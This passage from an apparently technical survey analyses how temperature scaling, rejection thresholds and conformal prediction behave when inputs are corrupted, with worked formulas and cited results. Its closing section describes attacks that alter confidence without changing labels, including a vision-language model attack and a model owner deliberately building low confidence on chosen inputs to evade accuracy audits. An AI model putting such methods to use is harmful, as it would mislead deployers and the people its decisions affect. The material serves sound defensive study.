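Confidence can also stay high when the parts of an input contradict one another. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models that take video, sound and text together. Each question concerned one object or event, such as a barking dog, and they corrupted the input by replacing the video, sound or text with material about something else. When all three agreed, every model answered more than 85% of the questions correctly. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that the models should almost always abstain. Two of the models,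 VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4, responded correctly less than 20% of the time when they answered without written reasoning, and even models that abstained more readily were correct only 33% to 82% of the time. Confidence still stayed at roughly 60% to 100%.

This is weaker evidence about temperature scaling than the image studies. Replacing the content changes the correct response, so it isn't covariate shift. Al Nazi and colleagues also measured the models' own token probabilities without fitting a temperature, and the models, which include Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current models. Still, a single temperature would have worked poorly here. If confidence is about the same when the model should answer and when it should abstain, any temperature that suits one case will be wrong for the other.

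### How corruption moves the needed temperature

The needed temperature is the one that minimises the log loss on the corrupted inputs. It satisfies the same zero-slope condition as the fitted temperature, but with the averages taken over the corrupted inputs and their true labels. In one simple model, the needed temperature can be written as a formula.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and let $\delta$ be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2. Among inputs from class 1, $\delta$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Among inputs from class 2, it has mean $-\mu$ and the same variance. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of class 1 for an input with logit difference $\delta$ are

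$$\frac{(\delta+\mu)^2 - (\delta-\mu)^2}{2v} = \frac{2\mu}{v}\,\delta.$$

At temperature $T$, the network's log-odds are $\delta/T$. The two agree for every input when

$$T = \frac{v}{2\mu}.$$

In this model, the needed temperature makes the confidence correct at every margin as well as on average. Corruption can shift the logits randomly, which increases $v$ and raises the needed temperature. It can also weaken the response, scaling every logit by some $c < 1$. This scales $\mu$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$, so the needed temperature is also scaled by $c$.

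The table starts from a network calibrated on clean inputs, with $\mu = 4$ and $v = 8$. Accuracy is the probability that $\delta$ has the right sign, $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{v})$.

| Change to the logits | $\mu$ | $v$ | Accuracy | Needed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Random shifts with variance 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Random shifts with variance 24 | 4 | 32 | 0.76 | 4 |
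| All logits halved | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Shifts with variance 8, then all logits halved | 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 1 |

Two rows have an accuracy of 0.84, but one needs a temperature of 2 and the other needs no change, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't determine the right temperature. If the engineer has already scaled the logits by a fitted temperature, the last column gives the factor to multiply that temperature by.

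Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives $\mu$ and $v$ for a linear graph network, which classifies each node of a graph, such as a person in a social network, by averaging its neighbours' features. Here $h$ is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class, and $\rho$ is the squared strength of the class signal in each node's features divided by the variance of their noise. Averaging makes $\mu$ proportional to $2h-1$, because neighbours from the other class cancel part of the signal. It makes $v$ proportional to $4h(1-h)\rho + 1$, where the first term comes from the random mix of neighbours and the 1 from the noise in their features.

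Now add feature noise with $\gamma$ times the variance of the original noise. The mean stays the same and $v$ becomes proportional to $4h(1-h)\rho + 1 + \gamma$. For a network that was calibrated beforehand, the needed temperature becomes

$$T = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{4h(1-h)\rho + 1}.$$

With $h = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the required temperature is 1.61 when noise doubles the feature variance ($\gamma = 1$) and 3.44 when $\gamma = 4$. In this model, extra noise always causes overconfidence.

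Changing the graph itself can raise or lower the needed temperature. If the share of same-class edges falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the signal weakens and the needed temperature rises to 3.6. If the share instead rises to 0.85, the neighbours become more informative than the network's confidence implies, and the needed temperature falls to 0.79.

In simulated graphs with a range of values for $h$ and $\rho$, the formula's predictions of the needed temperature were off by 0.11 on average. The simulations share the formula's assumptions, so this is good evidence for the algebra but weaker evidence about other networks. A linear network's response grows in proportion to the noise, so it can't show the weakened response that Kang and colleagues measured in later layers. The claim that noise always raises the needed temperature is therefore a guess for image networks.

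Bahi also added feature noise to five real graphs. The table compares the ECE with no scaling, with a temperature fitted before the noise was added, and with the needed temperature, which Bahi computed from the noisy graph's labels.

| Graph | Unscaled | Temperature fitted before the noise | Needed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
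| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

A single temperature was enough to calibrate every noisy graph, including roman-empire, which has 18 classes. The errors in the middle column come mostly from using the wrong temperature. Calibrating with one temperature depends on every node receiving the same kind of noise. When Bahi perturbed only half of the nodes in a separate simulation, no single temperature suited the whole graph.

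### When the fitted temperature helps, does nothing or harms

The log loss on corrupted inputs, like that on clean inputs, is convex in $\beta = 1/T$, and its minimum is at the needed temperature. Scaling moves $\beta$ from 1, its value in an unscaled network, to the fitted value. The loss falls if $\beta$ moves towards the minimum without passing it, so the effect of scaling depends on where the fitted and needed temperatures lie relative to 1.

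| Fitted on clean data | Needed on corrupted data | Effect of scaling on the log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | The fitted value or higher | Lowers it |
| Above 1 | Between 1 and the fitted value | Could lower or raise it |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Raises it |
| Close to 1 | Any value | Changes it little |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Raises it |
| Below 1 | Between the fitted value and 1 | Could lower or raise it |
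| Below 1 | The fitted value or lower | Lowers it |

The ECE usually follows the log loss, but it doesn't have to, as the street scenes show.

Most image classifiers are overconfident on clean images and more so on corrupted ones, which puts them in the top row. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results fit this pattern, as do Chakraborty and colleagues' results under Gaussian noise. Temperature scaling improves calibration here, even when it leaves most of the error in place.

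Temperature scaling can have little effect for two reasons. The clean network may already be nearly calibrated, so the fitted temperature is close to 1, or the margins on corrupted inputs may be so large that dividing them by a modest temperature barely changes the confidence. Either reason could explain the result for the untrained encoder in the satellite study, which had an ECE of 0.65 under cloud at strength 3 that scaling changed by only 0.001.

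Temperature scaling is most likely to do harm when the fitted temperature is below 1. This happens when a network is underconfident on clean data, so scaling sharpens its probabilities. If corruption then makes the network overconfident, the sharpening increases the overconfidence. Suppose a two-class network has margins of 2 and a fitted temperature of 0.62. Scaling raises its confidence from 0.88 to 0.96. If noise reduces the accuracy to 0.75 and leaves the size of the margins unchanged, the network is overconfident by 21 points with scaling and by 13 without it.

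Temperatures below 1 occur in practice. The value of 0.62 comes from a 2026 study of brain scans, and the tumour-segmentation networks of Kirscher and colleagues must also have had a temperature below 1. Scaling reduced their ECE on brain scans from 0.340 to 0.005, with a log loss of 0.025 afterwards. A wrong prediction gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so it has a log loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The networks were therefore wrong on at most about 3.6% of the scan. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so nearly all of the original 0.340 was underconfidence, which only a temperature below 1 could have removed. Kirscher and colleagues did not test corrupted scans, so the prediction that sharpening would do harm there is an inference.

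The Criteo result supports the inference more directly. At the median, the log loss was 0.788 without scaling and 0.829 with it. An infinite temperature ($\beta = 0$) would give a loss of 0.693. Because the loss is convex in $\beta$, no temperature above 1 ($0 < \beta < 1$) could have raised it above 0.788. Scaling did raise it, so the fitted temperature was below 1. This assumes that both medians come from the same strength of corruption, which is likely because the loss grows with the share of random entries.

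The same explanation probably applies to roman-empire, the only one of the five graphs that scaling harmed. Before any noise was added, the network's confidence on this graph was 7 points below its accuracy, so a temperature fitted at that point would almost certainly be below 1, although Bahi doesn't report its value. As Bahi increased the noise, the gap reversed and grew to 57 points of overconfidence. These figures contradict Bahi's statement that the gap never changes sign on the real graphs, but they don't contradict the theory, which assumes that the network is calibrated before noise is added.

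The mixed results under cloud fit as well. Nearly all of Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers were overconfident under cloud, and scaling can increase an overconfident classifier's error only by making it more confident, which requires a temperature below 1. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the largest errors on clean images, 0.064 and 0.062, but under cloud scaling harmed Swin-Tiny and helped Prithvi. The simplest explanation is that Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and Prithvi was overconfident. Underconfidence is plausible for such classifiers because Lehmann and colleagues chose the weight penalty for accuracy alone, and a strong penalty keeps the logits small.

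A fitted temperature below 1 is not always harmful on corrupted inputs. If corruption mainly weakens the network's response, the needed temperature stays below 1 and sharpening still helps. An engineer can't check this without labelled corrupted data, but does know the fitted temperature before deployment. When it is below 1 and the system is likely to meet noisy inputs, leaving the network unscaled may be the safer choice. The network will then be underconfident on clean inputs, which usually makes a system reject some usable answers, whereas overconfidence makes it give answers it should have rejected.

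## What happens to a fixed rejection threshold

Most systems keep the temperature and rejection threshold chosen on clean data. Noise then changes how many inputs pass the threshold and how often the system answers those inputs correctly. Depending on the network and the noise, the system may answer inputs it should reject, or reject almost every input.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, while working on machines that read printed characters, Chi-Keung Chow showed how to derive the threshold from the losses assigned to each outcome. Suppose the loss is $e$ for a wrong answer, $r$ for a rejection, and zero for a right answer.

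1. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, answering costs $e(1-p)$ on average.
2. Rejecting costs $r$, whatever the input.
3. Answering is cheaper when $e(1-p) < r$, which is the same as $p > 1 - r/e$.
4. The system doesn't know $p$, so it uses the confidence instead.

If the loss from an error is ten times the loss from a rejection, the threshold is 0.9. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so the system should never reject if the loss from a rejection is at least half the loss from an error.

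Only step 4 depends on calibration. If 90% of the predictions with confidence 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level, then no other rule that uses confidence alone has a lower expected loss than the threshold. Noise doesn't change the losses for errors and rejections, so answering and rejecting still have the same expected loss at 90% accuracy, but predictions with confidence 0.9 may no longer be right 90% of the time.

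The harm depends on whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones. If it does, only the break-even point has moved, and a new threshold or a new temperature will fix the problem. If noise has mixed right and wrong answers together at every level of confidence, rescaling can't separate them.

In the two-class model from the previous section, the logit difference in favour of the true class has mean 4 and variance 8 on clean inputs, and the network is calibrated at $T = 1$. The table compares the effect of a 0.9 threshold at that temperature and at the needed temperature.

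| Change to the logits | Accuracy with no threshold | Answered at $T=1$ | Wrong among those | Answered at needed $T$ | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 75% | 1.9% | 75% | 1.9% |
| All halved | 92% | 45% | 0.3% | 75% | 1.9% |
| All doubled | 92% | 88% | 4.0% | 75% | 1.9% |
| Random shifts with variance 24 | 76% | 76% | 18% | 21% | 5.6% |

Halving or doubling the logits leaves the ranking intact but puts the fixed threshold in the wrong place. A temperature that undoes the scaling restores the original performance exactly. For the halved logits, keeping $T = 1$ and lowering the threshold to 0.75 would have the same effect.

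Random shifts damage the ranking of inputs by confidence. At the required temperature of 4, a confidence of 0.9 again corresponds to 90% accuracy, but the system can answer only 21% of inputs. If it had to answer 76% of them, 18% of its answers would be wrong at any temperature, because temperature scaling with two classes can't change which inputs rank highest.

### One input before and after noise

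In the earlier example, every input has a margin of 4, the fitted temperature is 2, and the network is right 88% of the time. The confidence is also 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects every input. This is correct under Chow's rule, because at 88% accuracy answering has a slightly higher expected loss than rejecting.

Now add noise that shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 8. At $T = 2$ the system answers when the new margin exceeds $2\log 9 \approx 4.39$, whichever class is ahead. The original class leads by that much with probability

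$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{4.39-4}{8}\right) \approx 0.480,$$

and the other class does with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.39-4}{8}\right) \approx 0.147.$$

The system therefore answers about 63% of the time. Of those answers, $0.480/0.627 \approx 77\%$ keep the original label. The original label is right 88% of the time and the flipped label 12%, so the accuracy of the answers is $0.77 \times 0.88 + 0.23 \times 0.12 \approx 0.70$. Their average confidence is about 0.98.

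If a rejection has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 10, the fixed threshold gives an average loss of about 2.24 per noisy input, of which 1.87 comes from errors. Rejecting every noisy input would be better, with a loss of 1 per input.

No other threshold gives 90% accuracy here. An input with a noisy margin of $m$ has kept its label with probability $1/(1+e^{-m/8})$, so even at very large margins the accuracy can't exceed the original 88%. Even 80% accuracy at the threshold would require raising the threshold to 0.9998, and the system would then answer only 6% of inputs. This example has both failures, since the threshold is far too low and the ranking is too weak for a better threshold to help much.

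### Measured failures of ranking

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about images. Each model saw about 100 photographs of food and chose the name of each dish from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths. Ferdous measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer.

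Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence worked well under most degradations. Under the strongest glare, accuracy was 0.87 and the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.91. The strongest low-light setting cut brightness to 15% and added Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean photographs to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but average confidence fell by only 0.057. The AUC was 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance. The other model, SmolVLM, fell to an accuracy of 0.42 and an AUC of 0.54.

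The strongest glare is a better baseline for the AUC than the clean photographs because it produced about 13 errors to rank. Accuracy on the 100 clean photographs was 99%, so their AUC of 0.92 is based on about one error and is hardly informative.

Ferdous also fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean photographs and found that it raised the ECE in the darkest condition from 0.650 to 0.756. The starting ECE matches a different measure, the confidence the model stated in words, which stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The ECE rose because the temperature was below 1. A temperature of 0.50 turns a confidence of 0.87 into about 0.98, while accuracy was 0.22. Ferdous instead attributes the increase to the lack of information in a nearly constant signal, which explains why scaling couldn't improve the ranking but not why calibration got worse.

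Text noise can have a similar effect. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with every word of the answer hidden and reveal the words over several passes. They tested one, LLaDA 8B, on 400 school mathematics problems, with and without swapped letters. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to its words.

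The swapped letters cut accuracy from 0.560 to 0.373, while average confidence went from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUC fell from 0.666 to 0.575. On the noisy problems, average confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Temperature scaling cut the ECE on the noisy problems from 0.610 to 0.133 and left the AUC at 0.575. It also cut the share of wrong answers that had confidence above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4%. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.95 would accept nearly every error before scaling and almost none after, but it would probably reject most of the right answers too. Without any threshold, 62.8% of the answers were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 57.5%, and temperature scaling can't improve on that.

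Another score in the same experiment shows that a low ECE doesn't guarantee that a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yadav and colleagues trained a detector to recognise corrupted text from the model's internal state, then used its output as a confidence score. Its ECE was 0.012, the lowest of any method they tried, but its AUC was only 0.533. They argue that the detector had to fail because it gives every possible answer to a question the same score. But a rejecting system ranks questions, each with one answer, so a score that depends only on the question could still work. More likely, the detector failed because the amount of corruption was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

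They also compared diffusion models with ordinary language models, which write one word after another.

| Model | Type | Wrong answers above 0.95, noisy | AUC, clean | AUC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 99.2% | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 18.0% | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Ordinary | 2.2% | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 8.9% | 0.624 | 0.612 |

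The table doesn't support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that noise harms ranking more in diffusion models. Both diffusion models ranked answers worse than both ordinary models under noise, but they were also worse on average on clean text, by almost the same amount. Ranking worsened most in LLaMA 3, an ordinary model, which had the fewest wrong answers with confidence above 0.95. Counting errors above a fixed threshold is therefore a poor way to compare how well models rank their answers.

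### When the system stops answering

Experiments with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes instead of one, show the opposite outcome. The engineer chooses how often the set should contain the true class, and the method finds a threshold that achieves this on data like the calibration data.

1. For each of $n$ held-out labelled examples, compute the score $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.
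2. For a target of 90%, sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new input, include every class whose probability is at least $1-q$.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its true-class score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. This guarantees at least a 90% chance that the score falls in the first 90 positions and the set therefore contains the true class. Statisticians call this probability "coverage". We call it "label coverage" here to distinguish it from the share of inputs that a system answers.

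The set includes classes with a probability of at least $1-q$ (0.03 when $q = 0.97$), so it is empty when even the most probable class is below that value. An empty set is therefore the same as a rejection by a confidence threshold of $1-q$.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (*Predicted Class Correction*, 2026) set such a threshold on clean ImageNet photographs for a label coverage of 90%. They then applied it to ImageNet-C, a version of the dataset with 15 kinds of corruption, at strengths 3 and 5 out of 5. The last column of the table is the label coverage divided by the share of non-empty sets.

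| Corruption and strength | Empty sets | Label coverage | Non-empty sets with the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 6.3% | 84.1% | 90% |
| Contrast, 3 | 17.1% | 60.0% | 72% |
| Elastic distortion, 5 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 20.1% | 50.9% | 64% |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 54.5% | 9.6% | 21% |
| Low contrast, 5 | 75.7% | 5.3% | 22% |

Under the strongest loss of contrast, the classifier rejected three-quarters of the images. The corruption probably shrank the logits, which spreads the probability over a thousand classes and leaves none above the threshold. Under strong Gaussian noise, the classifier rejected more than half the images, whereas the vision transformer that Chakraborty and colleagues tested stayed confident under such noise.

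Even with this many images rejected, the sets the system did give under the strongest contrast loss contained the true class only 22% of the time. The rejection rate was also a poor predictor of label coverage. Elastic distortion at strength 5 and contrast at strength 3 produced almost the same share of empty sets, but label coverage was 26% for one and 60% for the other. Octadion and colleagues do not claim guaranteed coverage here, because corruption breaks the assumption of a shared distribution.

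### How temperature changes conformal thresholds

On clean data, changing the temperature preserves the guarantee as long as the engineer recomputes $q$ afterwards, but it can change the size of the sets considerably. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, compared three ways of scoring classes. The first is the score above, $1-p_y$. The second, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the classes by probability and scores each class by adding its probability to those of all the classes ranked above it. The third, a regularised version of APS (RAPS), adds a penalty for classes far down the list.

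The table gives the average set size on clean images for a target of 90%, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Fitted $T$ | Simple score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

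Label coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. With APS and RAPS, though, better calibration made the prediction sets larger. Dabah and Tirer prove that raising $T$ above 1 lowers the threshold for both methods, because a higher $T$ never raises the total probability of the top few classes. The sets grow because the totals on typical images fall more than the threshold does.

Suppose a difficult held-out image determines the threshold. Its probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06, and its true class is the third, so the threshold is the sum of the first three, 0.94. A typical new image has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and its top two classes are enough to reach 0.94. At $T = 2$, the difficult image gives a threshold of 0.87. The typical image's probabilities become 0.64, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, so its top two classes total only 0.79 and the set needs a third.

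The larger sets do help the classes with the worst coverage. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50 and APS, the worst 5% of classes missed the target label coverage by an average of 12.6 points before scaling and 9.0 points after. Dabah and Tirer therefore suggest using two temperatures, one to calibrate the reported confidence and another to balance set size against even coverage across classes. Neither temperature restores the coverage guarantee on noisy inputs, because the threshold is still set on clean ones.

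### Confidence thresholds and entropy thresholds

With two classes, every confidence threshold has an equivalent entropy threshold that accepts the same inputs, so switching to entropy would not have helped in the example with a margin of 4. Converting between the two is easy to get wrong. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, write that a limit of 0.1 bits requires a probability of about 0.93. The correct value is 0.987, and a probability of 0.93 has an entropy of 0.37 bits. An engineer who set a limit of 0.1 bits based on their figure would reject many predictions that they meant to accept.

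With more than two classes, a confidence threshold and an entropy threshold can disagree about which of two inputs to accept. Suppose a ten-class model gives input A a probability of 0.60 for one class and 0.40 for another. For input B, it gives one class 0.70 and splits the remaining 0.30 equally among the other nine. The entropy is 0.67 nats for A and 1.27 nats for B. A confidence threshold of 0.65 accepts B and rejects A, while an entropy threshold of 1 nat accepts A and rejects B.

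The range of entropies possible at a given confidence widens as the number of classes $K$ grows. For a confidence $c$ of at least 1/2, the entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability and highest when the other $K-1$ classes share it equally. The difference is $(1-c)\log(K-1)$. A prediction with confidence 0.9 can therefore have an entropy between 0.33 and 0.54 nats with ten classes, and between 0.33 and 1.02 with a thousand. An entropy threshold copied from a ten-class system to a thousand-class one may reject predictions that are just as likely to be right as those it accepted before.

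Under Chow's rule, confidence is a better rejection score than entropy, because the expected loss depends only on whether the answer is right. The spread of the remaining probability matters only if some mistakes are worse than others, and even then entropy is the wrong measure because it ignores which classes the probability goes to. Entropy may still be useful for foreign images, where a wide spread can mean that no class fits.

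### The selective-classification gap

Comparing a system with an ideal one of the same accuracy shows how much a better ranking could improve it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* defines the ideal system as one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal system's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage.

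LLaDA, for example, answered 37.2% of the noisy problems correctly, so its ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is $0.372/0.5 = 74.4\%$. Its actual accuracy was 42.5%, a gap of about 32 points. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but none of this gap, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

The paper attributes the gap between ideal and actual accuracy to five sources: labels that the input doesn't fully determine, a classifier too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift. It presents their sum as an upper bound on the gap, but the bound fails as written. Suppose class 1 is correct on 30% of inputs, nothing in the input helps to predict which, and the classifier always answers class 1. At 30% coverage the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.3, a gap of 0.7.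 The paper's formulas give 0.3 for label noise and zero for both the classifier's simplicity and its ranking. With unlimited data and no shift, the other two terms are also zero, so the sum is only 0.3.

The list is still a useful guide to possible causes. The ranking term can be interpreted on its own as the accuracy the system would gain at the same coverage if it accepted the inputs on which the classifier is truly most likely to be right. Measuring this term exactly requires knowing the true probability that the classifier is right on each input, whereas measuring the whole gap requires only labels.

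In the paper's experiments, the gap between the accuracy-coverage curve and the ideal grew under distribution shift. It widened as the corruption of CIFAR-10 images got stronger, and also when a cancer detector was tested on tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite images under cloud.

### Rejecting on a separate score

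Many systems reject inputs based on a separate score for how unfamiliar the input looks, such as its distance from the training examples in the network's internal features, instead of confidence. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call the usual procedure reject-or-classify. The engineer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the score on clean validation images. The system rejects any input that scores above the threshold and classifies the rest with temperature-scaled probabilities. The temperature therefore has no effect on which inputs the system rejects.

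A fixed rejection threshold on an unfamiliarity score has three problems. The score and the class probabilities can't influence each other, so the system may reject an unusual photograph that is easy to classify. The system also makes every rejection with complete certainty, which can't be calibrated. And if the score grows too slowly on unfamiliar inputs, nothing in the procedure corrects it.

Their alternative treats rejection as an extra class. They relabel the most unfamiliar 5% of validation images as that class and fit a curve that turns the unfamiliarity score into a rejection logit. For an image with a rejection logit of 5 and class logits of 9 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.98, so the system answers. If the class logits are 3 and 1 instead, rejection has a probability of 0.87, so the system rejects the image.

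This helped with foreign images but not with corrupted ones. On photographs of plants outside the ImageNet classes, the new method cut the error by 0.2 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the unfamiliarity score. On ImageNet-C, it raised the error by 0.2 to 1.0 points for all four scores. The ECE on ImageNet-C was between 48% and 67% with reject-or-classify, and the new method changed it by less than 2 points in either direction. This is probably because Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz fitted everything on clean images, so the curve contained no information about corruption. Their error measure also counts every rejection of a corrupted image as a mistake, even when the classifier would have been wrong, so it doesn't measure whether the system rejected the right images.

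### What a deployer should measure

Coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, is the easiest quantity to monitor because it needs no labels. A sudden change in coverage is a good reason to investigate, but errors can rise even when coverage is stable. In the two-class model, random shifts moved coverage only from 75% to 76% but raised the error rate among the answers from 1.9% to 18%.

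Measuring selective risk requires labels. A deployer should measure it together with coverage, at the threshold in use, on clean inputs and on each kind and strength of noise the system is likely to encounter. Multiplying the errors and rejections by their costs then shows whether the system still does better than rejecting everything. Accuracy on inputs with confidence near the threshold, say between 0.88 and 0.92, directly tests step 4 of Chow's rule. The ECE is a poor substitute because it averages over all levels of confidence, most of which may be far from the threshold.

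If the accuracy near the threshold is wrong, the next step is to check the ranking, using the AUC or the whole curve of selective risk against coverage. A good curve means a new threshold is enough. If no point on the curve has an acceptable combination of risk and coverage, the system needs a different score or model.

These results can disagree with one another and with tests on foreign inputs. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured them separately for ultrasound image classifiers in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*. They trained each design ten times. A plain network with temperature scaling met their standard for log loss on both datasets and ranked its errors well. It passed their check for foreign inputs on lung images but failed it on fetal images, so Song and colleagues recommend the plain network only for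 familiar inputs.

The test set also has to be large enough to measure a low error rate. If a system answers 100 test inputs without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers with no errors. If the system answers only a fifth of noisy inputs, 1,500 of them must be collected and labelled for each noise condition. Setting the threshold for a chosen coverage needs less data. With a target of 75% and 400 validation inputs, coverage on new inputs of the same kind will typically be within about 2 percentage points of the target.

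## Perturbations chosen to mislead confidence

Tests on corrupted inputs measure how well a system handles noise that nobody designed to mislead it. An attacker who can alter the input will look for the most harmful change of a given size, which can do far more damage than random noise of the same size.

For an input with $N$ pixel values, a perturbation along the margin's gradient shifts the margin about $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as random noise of the same length, as long as the margin stays linear. In the earlier 224 × 224 colour image example, random noise moved the margin by about 3.9, so a perturbation along the gradient would move it by about 1,500. The margin wouldn't stay linear that far, but an attacker rarely needs more than a small fraction of that shift.

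### Changing confidence without changing the label

Most adversarial attacks are designed to change the predicted label, so anyone who monitors accuracy will notice if they succeed often enough. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that leaves every predicted label the same. It moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified inputs further away. Accuracy does not change, but the network becomes more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

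Their example is a lender that grants a loan only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The model's predictions would not change, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

Such an attack also needs a smaller change than an attack on the label. At $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.9 accepts inputs with margins above 4.39. If an input has a margin of 5, an attacker must reduce the margin by 5 to flip the label, but only by 0.61 to get the input rejected.

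The harm depends on whether the perturbation raises or lowers confidence. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10 while rejecting any answer has a loss of 1. On clean inputs, the confidence threshold accepts 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

| Attack | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2 | 38 |
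| Raises confidence in wrong answers | 80 | 10 | 110 |
| Lowers confidence in right answers | 0 | 2 | 118 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 190 |

The system would have a loss of 100 if it answered every input or if it rejected every input. Under any of these attacks, it would have a lower loss without its threshold.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 0.005, or about one of 255 brightness levels. They treated the target network as unknown, apart from its predicted labels, and designed the changes on other networks. For a ResNet-50, the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels rose from 7.0% to 43.7%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The stand-in networks were also ResNet-50s, which favoured the attacker. For EfficientNetB0, a different architecture, the average risk rose from 6.9% to 18.5%.

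They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to reject an input, this time with full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of inputs and misclassified 0.67% of those. The attack raised this error rate to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all inputs, so accepting all of these errors at the same coverage would give an error rate of $6.46/77.8 = 8.30\%$. The attack therefore made the network accept almost all of its errors.

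The attack requires knowing which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an attacker could estimate this with another accurate model, or could raise confidence in one outcome, such as approving a loan, whether or not it is correct. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a model's owner can also be the attacker, by building a model with artificially low confidence on chosen kinds of input. The labels remain correct, so an audit of accuracy would miss it, but the people those inputs describe would be rejected more often.

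### A fixed threshold on a vision-language model

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended the attack to four models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and required the whole written answer to stay identical. They tested seven ways of measuring confidence on three sets of questions. On clean images, the median AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower for every combination of model and question set.

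That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker who doesn't can instead lower confidence where it starts high and raise it where it starts low. Exactly reversing the clean ranking would turn an AUC of 0.80 into 0.20, so a confidence measure that works well on clean images also helps the attacker choose which confidences to lower and which to raise. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the measures, and the AUC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

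They then set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images and kept it fixed. In the worst case, the attack caused 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers to be accepted. For one model, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182, on a test set where accepting every answer would have given 0.5.

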